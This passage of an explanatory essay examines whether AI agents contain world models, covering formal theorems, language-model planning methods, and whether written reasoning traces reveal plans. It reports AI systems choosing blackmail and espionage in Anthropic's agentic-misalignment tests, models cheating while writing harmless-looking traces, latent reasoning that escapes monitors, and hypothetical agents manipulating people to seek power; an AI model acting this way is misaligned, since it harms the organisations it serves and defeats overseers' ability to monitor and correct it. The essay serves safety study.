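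Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are rarely equally good at everything.

But these agents were model-based. The tester saw only their choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that already exists. It doesn't test whether a network that starts without a world model would learn one in training, which is the case that matters for language models.

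### Agents that look one step ahead

Another theorem in the paper covers agents whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent can be perfect even if its choices place no bounds on the transition probabilities. Suppose a room has two buttons that do exactly the same thing, and an agent wants the light on at the next step. Pressing either button is optimal whether the buttons work 1% or 99% of the time, so the agent's choice doesn't reveal the probability. An agent with a longer task might need to know how often the buttons work, to decide between pressing one repeatedly and fetching a lamp.

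The result shows only that short-sighted agents can do without a world model, not that they have none. It gives some support to the idea that foresight matters most for agents with distant goals, the same kind of agents described in the early arguments about power-seeking.

### The good regulator

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The title is stronger than the theorem. As Richens and colleagues explain, Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. They interpreted this fixed response as a model.

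But the fixed response could be the same for every state. If the best way to keep a room at a steady temperature is to leave the window shut in all weather, then under the theorem, the shut window would count as a model of the weather. The lookup robot's list would also count as a model.

John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In his version, the regulator observes the system and stores information about it in memory before receiving a goal. If there are enough different possible goals, the regulator can't store only what matters for one of them. Its memory has to preserve everything the observations revealed about the probabilities of the system's possible states.

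Both this repair and the 2025 theorem assume a variety of goals, which the original theorem did not. An agent that only has to keep a room warm may do so perfectly by leaving the window shut, but that isn't enough if it might also have to cool the room. The main difference is that Wentworth's result concerns what a regulator remembers about the system's state, while Richens and his colleagues recover information about the effects of actions.

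### New goals and changed environments

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved a related theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They showed that agents that can adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in an unchanging environment. Their example is abstract, but a similar one is a robot that looks after a boiler with a pressure gauge. If the pressure and the gauge reading always change together, the robot can learn how its actions affect the pair and pursue any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. If someone jams the needle, the robot needs to know which one moves the other.

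When an operator changes a password or rewires an off switch, the agent's environment changes. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it does not guarantee that a broadly competent agent could cope with such a change. The earlier theorem is more relevant, but only for agents that have already shown they can adapt to many changes.

### Containing a model without using it

The conference version of the 2025 paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" fits the proof better than "need". The theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities, but it does not show that the agent uses them. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

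A huge table like Block's could meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem if it stored the best action for every goal and every history up to some length. It would be a goal-conditioned agent with a very low failure rate, and a tester could recover the transition probabilities from its entries. The theorem therefore implies that the table contains a world model, even though it would not predict anything when it acted. But the table has no world model under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed for neural networks.

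Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much a policy reveals when it is the best one for a single goal. They describe the goals in the 2025 theorem as unnatural and use ordinary reward functions instead. In an environment with n states and m actions, where n no longer means depth, the best policy carries

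n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, provided that the observer knows the policy is optimal and starts out with no idea which environment is the real one.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 46 bits. A full transition model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so success at one task reveals only a small part of it. The formula also gives the space needed to list one of m actions for each of n states, so a lookup robot can store all of the policy's information about the world.

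The practical argument against a lookup table is its size. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. A network with limited storage that handled most of these goals would have to calculate many of its answers, probably using something like a transition model. This is a reasonable inference about real networks, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

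The distinction between encoding a model and using it matters less if another system can extract the encoded information. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate transition model can help find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. They suggest this might explain how training on a few simple tasks could prepare an agent for many others. The same model would work equally well for harmful objectives, but a system would still have to use it to search for a plan.

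### Agents that are good at some things

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent will succeed at every kind of goal. It considers agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. It proves that if such an agent is imperfect and goals can be deep enough, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal at which the agent does worse than that rate allows.

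This does not contradict the 2025 theorem, which applies to one maximum depth at a time. But it undermines the claim that even a poor agent must have an almost perfect model if its goals are deep enough, because an imperfect agent of this type can't maintain a fixed failure rate at unlimited depth. The proof is less decisive for agents with memory, which can track their progress through a long sequence.

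Richens and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. Their proof needs success on only a small set of goals for each transition, although they state the theorem for all goals. Lu and colleagues take this further by certifying one transition at a time. If an agent does well at a set of goals that depend only on that transition, its estimate must satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

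Here n is again the depth. For a P of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.037, half the earlier bound. For a P of 0.001, it is about 0.0063, slightly above the earlier bound, so the new bound does not help with rare disasters.

To test the idea, they trained an agent in a maze with 625 positions and worked out which transitions they could certify. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often got stuck in loops. Like the agents in the 2025 experiment, this agent planned with a model it had built from experience, so neither experiment tests model-free learning.

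Certification also requires the tester to know the true transition probability in advance, or to have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. An observer who assumed that the agent knew what it was doing, without checking against the true probability, might then attribute the wrong beliefs to it.

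### Harm that nobody can undo

The assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other excludes irreversible outcomes, including the ones people worry about most. In such an environment, there is always some way to repair a broken vase, restart a machine that has been switched off or bring back someone who has died.

The proof depends on this assumption because the agent must return to the same state for every attempt. The stiff door can withstand 50 pushes, but if one push could destroy it permanently, there might be no second attempt. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent knows the likely effects of an action that could end its operation or cause a permanent disaster.

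A tester might get round this by asking the agent to choose between a bet on one irreversible event and a bet on a run of repeatable ones. If the agent would rather bet on ten coin tosses all landing heads than on a single push destroying the door, it is acting as if the push has less than a one in a thousand chance of destroying the door. In principle, such choices could reveal the agent's estimate without repeated attempts. But the agent can't practise by repeatedly causing the disaster, so it would be hard to know whether its estimate was accurate.

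### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes removed this restriction for failure rates below one half. The limit is necessary for this method because an agent that tosses a coin to answer every either-or question can have a failure rate of 0.5, even though its answers contain no information about which option is better.

Randomness weakens the guarantee. With the same depth of 101 and δ of 0.1, the maximum error for a P of 0.5 rises from about 0.075 to 0.12. For a P of 0.001, it rises to about 0.037, more than 36 times the probability. Cifuentes also proved that for agents that don't choose at random, a tester needs only simple comparisons of two sequences, similar to those in the 20-state experiment.

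His paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states. A robot with a broken camera could wander at random until it had pushed the door 50 times, without ever knowing it had found the door. It only has to choose correctly which arm to raise at the start, and for that it needs to know the probability.

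This strategy works only because the goals have no deadlines. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to finish quickly. He also points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities. In an environment where everything looks the same, for instance, no observation could distinguish success from failure.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states differently. They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so a tester can recreate the same history and question the agent again. The tester can then recover a model of what the agent will observe. This assumption may suit simulated environments, but nobody can reset a hospital's computer network after an attack. Cifuentes's extension doesn't cover irreversible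 harm either, because it keeps the assumption that every state is reachable.

### Running the argument backwards

Both sides of the dispute about language models can use the 2025 theorem. Someone who thinks language-model agents are broadly competent can conclude that they contain a predictive world model. A sceptic such as LeCun can accept the theorem and argue that, because language models have no accurate world model, they can't be broadly competent.

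Richens and colleagues partly support the sceptic. They conclude that a general agent must learn a model of its environment, and that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model directly. In domains too complex or unpredictable to model in advance, they expect agents to need to keep learning while they act.

To decide between the two conclusions, researchers would have to test competence on a much wider range of goals than most benchmarks cover. The taxi network with the impossible street map found the shortest route on nearly every journey, but finding shortest routes is only one kind of task, so the theorem does not imply that the network had a coherent map.

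A full test would also take many questions. Even with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and possible next state. Asking 50 questions about each would take 100,000 in total, or about 12,000 if the tester halved the range of possible answers with each question. A company's computer network has far too many states for anyone to test it fully this way.

The sceptic's reversed argument also doesn't show that an agent without a general world model is harmless. Suppose an agent is excellent at stealing passwords and moving between servers, but incompetent at almost everything else. It would fail the theorem's test of broad competence, and an assessor could truthfully report that it had no general world model. It could still break into a company whose servers it understood.

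## Whether written reasoning can replace a built-in simulator

An agent that breaks into a company still has to work out what a command will do on a server it hasn't seen before. Language-model agents often do this in a written reasoning trace, which they produce before acting and which may include forecasts of what different actions would lead to. If those forecasts are accurate and the agent acts on them, the lack of a built-in simulator may make little difference.

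Suppose a language-model agent looks after a server, and tonight's backup won't fit on the disk. An invented trace might run as follows.

| Part | Text of the trace |
|---|---|
| Present state | The disk has 10 GB free and the backup needs 40 GB. |
| Candidate action | I could delete last month's logs. |
| Predicted result | That frees 60 GB, but on Friday the auditors will find the logs missing. |
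| Evaluation | Missing logs are worse than a late backup. |
| Candidate action | I could compress the logs instead. |
| Predicted result | That frees about 45 GB, and the auditors can still open them. |
| Evaluation | The backup fits and nothing is lost. |
| Choice | Compress the logs. |

The search robot in the corridor went through the same stages with its table and its planner. But written reasoning gives mixed results on the three tests of explicitness, which are whether a component was trained to predict, whether it can be located and whether it is consulted when acting. Anyone can find and read the predictions, which the model writes before it acts. An engineer can also type a question about a different state and action, although the model's answer may differ from what it would write in the middle of a task. However, its developers trained the whole network to continue text and then,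 usually, to produce answers that earn reward, rather than training a separate component to predict what happens to servers. Neither kind of training compares "that frees 60 GB" with what the disk does afterwards. It is harder to establish whether the model consults its own prediction, because it could have settled on compressing the logs before writing anything.

The predictions in a trace like this one are explicit, but they come from an implicit world model that has been prompted to write them down.

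### Why writing adds computing power

There is a mathematical reason to think that writing forecasts down lets a model do work it often couldn't do silently. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which uses the results of the one below. A network with 100 layers can therefore carry out only about 100 steps that depend on one another, however long the question is. When the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the bottom layer can use something the top layer computed. The number of dependent steps can then grow with the length of the text.

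A person following a long list of instructions for swapping five cups can write down the new order after every swap, and then needs only the last order and the next instruction. Announcing the final order at once requires combining all the swaps, and complexity theorists conjecture that no fixed number of parallel steps is enough for this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In its experiments, networks were trained to combine rearrangements of this kind and to do two other tasks that seem to need serial work. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps, but without written steps they either needed a great many layers or failed.

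*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of reasoning steps it writes. For an input of length n, writing a number of steps proportional to log n adds very little. With a number proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, and with a number polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

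The result for finite-state machines bears directly on world models. Such a machine follows the rule

qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ),

where q is the machine's state, σᵢ is its next input and δ is a fixed rule. If the inputs are actions, δ is a transition model without chance. So for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, including the corridor, some transformer can simulate a course of action by writing an amount of text proportional to the number of actions. The proofs use the written tokens as a machine's memory and carry out one step of the machine at a time, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

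These theorems concern what a network could do with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. The claim that networks can't do the same without written reasoning also depends on unproven conjectures.

Simulating one course of action is also easier than planning, which requires comparing several. With two moves to choose from at each step, a full search of the corridor covers 62 predicted states at a depth of five moves and about two million at a depth of 20. No agent could write out all two million, so something has to select which ones are worth writing out.

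### RAP and WebDreamer

Early attempts to use language models as simulators gave this decision to a search program. In a method called RAP, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used one language model, LLaMA-33B, in two roles. One prompt asked it to propose actions and another asked it to describe the state that would follow. A Monte Carlo tree search then decided which branch to extend, by choosing the action that maximized

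Q(s, a) + w√(ln N(s)/N(s, a)).

Q is the estimated future reward of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited that state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried that action there. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and w sets that term's weight.

The researchers tested RAP on Blocksworld, in which the model has to rearrange a few blocks into given stacks. With ordinary traces, which listed only actions, LLaMA solved 17% of problems that needed two moves, 2% of those that needed four and none that needed six. With 20 rounds of search, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. With ten ordinary attempts at each problem, it solved only 23%, 7% and 0%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the difference.

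Hao and his colleagues blame the earlier failures on the lack of an internal world model, but the predictions in RAP came from the same network under a different prompt. This suggests that LLaMA already had enough information to predict what moving a block would do, but lacked a procedure for eliciting the prediction, recording the state and going back when a plan failed. The researchers supplied that procedure, along with a list of the legal moves and a reward for each part of the goal that a state satisfied. RAP's advantage was much smaller in school mathematics, where it answered 48.6% of questions correctly with ten rounds of search, compared with 46.8% for taking the most common answer from ten ordinary traces.

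Many actions on a website, such as placing an order, can't be undone. Prediction is more useful there because an agent can't safely explore by trying everything. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a method in which GPT-4o describes in a sentence or two how a page would change after each candidate action. GPT-4o then scores each description as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if it would be off track. The agent takes the action with the highest average score, looks at the real page and begins again, much as a robot does under model-predictive control.

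On three sets of web tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6%, from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25%. On the first set, an agent that explored by actually clicking, and reset the website to go back, succeeded slightly more often, at 26.2%, but took about four times as long. When Gu and colleagues removed the written predictions and asked GPT-4o to score the candidate actions directly, most of the gain disappeared, so the predictions contributed to the improvement.

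The agent did best when it predicted one action ahead, and the benefit shrank when it predicted two or three. After the first predicted page, GPT-4o tended to propose actions that suited the task but weren't available on that page, so every imagined route looked plausible. An agent with this weakness could avoid an obvious mistake but would have trouble with a plan whose early steps look pointless.

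The researchers also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million examples of web pages before and after an action. (It is unrelated to the Dreamer agents that learn from simulated experience.) Dreamer-7B predicted almost as well as GPT-4o. The same network without that training gave no improvement on the first set of tasks. Dreamer-7B is a language model, but inside WebDreamer it is also an explicit world model, because engineers trained it to predict, can query it, and built an agent that consults it before acting.

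### How accurate the predictions are

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured prediction accuracy directly in five text-based environments, rather than inferring it from improvements in agents' performance. A language model read what had happened so far and the agent's next action, then predicted what the environment would return. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched exactly.

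| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

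Exact matching is a strict standard, especially in the last row, where a correct answer can take many forms. But the gap between the second and third columns matters for any plan of more than a few steps. If errors were independent, a predictor with 77% accuracy per step would get ten steps in a row right only 7% of the time, compared with 99% for one with 99.9% accuracy.

The trained models stayed reliable over longer runs. The researchers had agents act in the simulated environment, then replayed their actions in the real one. In the household, science and adventure environments, the replayed actions succeeded on average 91% to 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. In the shop the figure was 67%, mainly because the model had to invent search results. When the simulation began with real search results, the figure for GPT-4o's actions rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

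Agents also benefited from checking irreversible actions before taking them. WebShop ends as soon as the agent buys something, so the researchers let agents use the trained simulator to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9%, GPT-5's from 51% to 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with two checks but only to 25.6% with fifty, perhaps because repeated checking led the agent into situations unlike those in the simulator's training data.

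A sceptic could reasonably cite these results as support. The best simulators were small networks trained to predict one kind of environment, which is close to what LeCun recommends. Prompted models did much worse, so a general-purpose model's written forecasts were not yet a full replacement for a built-in simulator. But the prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores are for predicting the whole response word for word, while a planner needs to predict only the part that affects its decision. The agent with the full disk has to predict correctly that compressed logs will still open, but it can be wrong about the wording of the message that appears afterwards.

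### Whether the trace causes the decision

A written forecast could be accurate and still have no influence on what the agent does. The agent might have chosen to compress the logs as soon as it saw the full disk, and then written a plausible argument for doing so. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between traces that are part of the computation and traces that rationalise an answer afterwards. Researchers can look for the difference by cutting a trace short or altering a step. For example, they could replace the line about the auditors with one stating that nobody will need the logs again, and let the model continue. If it then deleted the logs, the written prediction would have affected its choice. This method intervenes on text instead of activations but has a similar limit, because it can't show that the model wrote down everything that influenced it.

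*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested such cuts on steps that models seemed to have made up after committing to an answer. Cutting the trace at these steps left the final answer as good or better more often than cutting it at matching steps elsewhere, so many of them were probably narration that didn't help produce the answer. The paper also reports that in the settings where writing helps most, the trace may be least informative about how the model reached its answer. This pattern came largely from tasks about planning a route through a network of points, which is a problem for anyone hoping to learn an agent's plans from its written reasoning.

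Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models' reasoning traces mention hints that influenced their answers. In a typical test, a question comes with a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model then switches to A more often than to the other options, the hint has influenced it, and researchers can check whether the trace mentions the professor. Models often left the hint out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, reported that the model used such clues much less than earlier models did, and hardly at all in some settings, which made the test less informative. The forum post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes the card but defends the method. Evidence that a model ignores hints does not show that its traces are faithful about anything else.

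A model can defer to a professor's opinion without reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about that opinion. METR therefore tested clues of varying difficulty on questions that models could not answer without them. When a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a clue, the resulting trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that take memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of its own thoughts. On this view, a trace can omit a great deal and still reveal a complicated plan, because the model needs the scratchpad to make one.

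*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports an exception to this reassuring result. On a difficult medical diagnosis task that the model could not do without a trace, the patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnosis, but the trace almost never mentioned that influence. The two findings are compatible because the model needed the trace to reach a diagnosis but probably not to take account of the patient's sex, whereas METR's models needed the trace to use the clue itself.

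When an agent plans, its written reasoning may be more likely to reveal its predictions than its preferences. Predicting how four servers will respond to a sequence of commands takes many dependent steps, which the agent may need to write down. Preferring one outcome to another may take no such steps, so the agent could misstate its preferences even if it reports every prediction honestly.

A trace can also be wrong even when the model needs it to reach an answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid steps, and did so more often on harder problems. The paper also cites a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues that when developers penalized bad reasoning in the trace during training, models continued to cheat but wrote harmless-looking traces.

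### What models manage without writing

Anyone relying on a model's written reasoning to reveal its plans needs to know how much the model can work out silently. One proposal, from Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, is to give a model easy mathematics problems and require an immediate answer. The model's time horizon is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The human times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates rather than measurements, so the scale is rough. It is also unclear how a time horizon in mathematics relates to a model's ability to predict what a system administrator will do.

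Language models clearly do some of this work without writing it down, as the look-ahead experiments with rhymes and arithmetic in Claude showed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have calculated a limit on how much serial work a transformer can do without writing, and Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises both results. Together with the theorems about depth, these results make it unlikely that a model of the standard design could work out a long and unfamiliar plan without writing. They are less reassuring about a plan the model has practised many times, since training can teach it to carry out such a plan without written reasoning.

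### Written plans for blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model working for an organisation chooses to harm it, as a disloyal employee might. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey study, reproduces an account of the experiments. The researchers gave models from every major provider considerable autonomy and obstructed their goals. In at least some cases, models from each provider were willing to commit acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could lead to someone's death. According to the account, this behaviour came from deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion or error. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

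Blackmail is a useful case because it works only through its effect on the victim, who has to believe the threat, care whether the secret gets out, and be able to give the blackmailer what it wants. A model that writes out this reasoning and then sends the threat has predicted how a person will react, and it appears to have chosen the threat because of that prediction. This is much closer to the foresight described in early arguments about AI risk than planning a rhyme is.

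The evidence that the models were reasoning strategically comes largely from what they wrote, so it is open to the same doubts about whether traces cause decisions. A model could also have copied both a villain's reasoning and his act from a story. Researchers could test this by editing the trace. If a model had written that the executive would give in, they could change this to a prediction that he would ignore the threat and call the police. If the model then dropped the blackmail, it would have been acting on its forecast. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent did something similar unprompted when it deleted its own program after writing down poor odds.

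The sceptical argument wouldn't gain much even if the written reasoning were a rationalisation. If the model chose blackmail first and invented the strategy afterwards, it still chose blackmail, through a process nobody could read.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Developers may not always have traces to read. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026) describes a dispute that week about Astra's design. Part of the network uses "recurrent depth", meaning it sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Each pass adds serial computation, as writing a token does, but leaves only numbers that people can't read.

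OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Many critics were more worried about the precedent. Looped networks can reportedly match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to go further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face largely because they could read the agents' traces.

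In theory, a model could simulate without writing out its reasoning. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a written trace allows, in the same number of passes. Such an agent could work through every row of the table about the full disk and output only the last one.

Written reasoning would change whether people could read a model's predictions. It would not make an implicit world model explicit, because engineers would still not have built a separate component for prediction.

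| | People can read the predictions | People can't read the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor | WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | RoboJEPA, without its video decoder |
| No separate predictor | Model with a reasoning trace | Model that reasons only in activations |

People who consider language models safer because they lack an explicit world model should therefore worry about systems in the lower right-hand corner. Such a system would look as harmless in its design documents as any other language model, but it would no longer write down the forecasts that currently give its operators some warning.

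If a model doesn't write down its forecasts, researchers might still recover them from its activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared models that write their reasoning with models that keep it in activations, and tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. Hidden reasoning was not always harder to monitor. In mathematics, monitors trained on translations of the hidden steps into words did about as well as other methods, but in question answering they fell short.

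## Whether building explicit world models reduces risk or moves it

Researchers could find a system's forecasts more easily if engineers built it to make them in one known place. LeCun's research programme would build agents this way, and he thinks it would also make them safer. In *World Models*, his Brown University lecture slides, LeCun (2026) contrasts language-model agents, which he says map each state directly to an action, with agents that plan with a world model, searching for actions that complete the task within safety limits.

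### Guardrails in the planner's costs

In LeCun's design, the planner adds a task cost and guardrail costs for each plan it considers. The task cost depends on the final predicted state and is lowest when the task is complete. The guardrail costs depend on the predicted states along the way and are high if something dangerous happens in one of them. In simplified notation, the planner minimizes

T(sₙ) + λ[G(s₁) + … + G(sₙ)],

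where T is the task cost, G the guardrail cost and λ the weight that engineers give to safety. RoboJEPA's planner has only a task cost, so adding G would give it a reason not to knock things over on the way to its goal.

LeCun (2024) described such systems as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that language models rely on fine-tuning. In an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that fine-tuning lets experts correct a model's answers to common questions, but there will always be unusual prompts that nobody trained it for. An agent that checks its plans against a fixed cost function could handle a situation it has never practised, if it predicts the results correctly.

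LeCun's company, AMI Labs, also promises "controllable and safe" systems in *Real World. Real Intelligence*, for uses such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. Investors gave the company $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

LeCun calls guardrails both costs and constraints, but costs and constraints can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the corridor has vases on both squares 3 and 4, breaking one has a cost of 100, and failing to reach square 6 has a cost of 1,000. A robot that minimises the total cost will break a vase, because it can't reach square 6 without landing on one. A robot with a strict rule against breaking vases will stay where it is. Strict rules are harder to apply in the real world, where almost any plan has some chance of causing harm and engineers must decide how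 much predicted risk to allow.

In a public conversation reported in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun admitted that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he compared the likelihood of AI causing harm to that of a jetliner accident. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, pointed out that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI very little.

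### Inspecting a plan before the agent acts

A planning agent has a plan before it acts, so somebody could check the plan first. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov suggests checking the states that the world model predicts and rejecting any plan whose predicted states include a catastrophe. He accepts that a powerful enough agent could learn to predict these checks and avoid them, but thinks the transparent structure gives the people checking a big advantage.

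People or guardrails can check a world model's predictions only if they can understand the predicted states. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls JEPA-style systems inherently opaque because they have no built-in way to make their representations readable. These systems also discard details. If the encoder left out a broken vase, for example, neither a person nor a guardrail could find it in the predicted state.

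"Inherently" may be too strong, since researchers can train probes on a JEPA as they did on Othello-GPT. But Vendrov's proposal requires someone to train those probes.

### Prediction without an agent

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to build the predictor and leave out the agent. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, summarises Bengio's 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI". Its world model forms theories from evidence, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, giving several possible answers with their probabilities. It takes no actions itself, but it could act as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the risk of each action the agent proposes. In simplified form,

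P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, θ) × P(θ | D),

where a is the action, D the evidence, and the sum runs over the theories θ. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a rival theory with a probability of 10% gives it a 30% chance. The overall risk is about 3.1%. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would underestimate it by a factor of 30.

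*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, proposes stronger assurance through a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines acceptable outcomes mathematically, and the verifier tries to prove that the AI system meets it in the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier could prove a limit on the probability of failure. Such a proof covers only what the world model includes. If the model of a power station leaves out the night-shift workers, an AI system could injure one of them even though the proof is correct.

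Worden argues that a guardrail's world model must cover people and society as well as physics, because AI systems often cause harm through how people react. He also thinks engineers should write the model with symbolic methods or ordinary software rather than train a neural network. He compares a neural network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, so that passing 120 tests gives little reason to trust its next answer. This comparison is too pessimistic, since interpretability researchers have found structure in some networks that predicts how they respond to new inputs. His alternative would also be hard to build, because nobody has written a reliable symbolic model of society.

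These programmes also disagree about what to build. LeCun advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models, while Bengio's proposal relies on probabilities to express doubt.

### Byrnes on the cost module

A perfect world model would not make an agent safe if the agent minimized the wrong costs. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part of LeCun's cost module, so that a highly capable agent would stay under control or care about people.

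LeCun's 2022 paper suggests giving an agent drives similar to hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out that each of these could lead the agent to seek power. If it wants a charged battery and predicts that people might refuse to charge it, it has a reason to manipulate them or to secure its own supply. It could also want control over anyone who might hurt it or fail to give it interesting things to do.

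Engineers could leave out drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, but an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. People have the same drives, but most also value kindness for its own sake. An agent without that motive might cooperate only while cooperation served its other goals.

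LeCun proposed social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain. He gave few details, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In Byrnes's version, people watch video recorded by a robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers then train a network to predict a combined score, freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

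An agent could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it for continuing. Byrnes doesn't claim it would necessarily do this, but sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't do something similar.

He traces the danger to two steps at which the system must generalize to unfamiliar situations. The frozen network has to judge scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic has to estimate the future intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. At both steps, the agent's search for low costs favors errors that make the cost too low. For example, the agent might discover that a strange texture in a video produces an exceptionally good score and start making such videos, or it might find a bizarre plan that the critic wrongly rates as wonderful.

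A commenter on the post said that the intrinsic cost would read the world model's states instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help with new scenes but would make the ratings harder to collect, because people would have to rate states they can't easily interpret. The states might also change meaning as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed.

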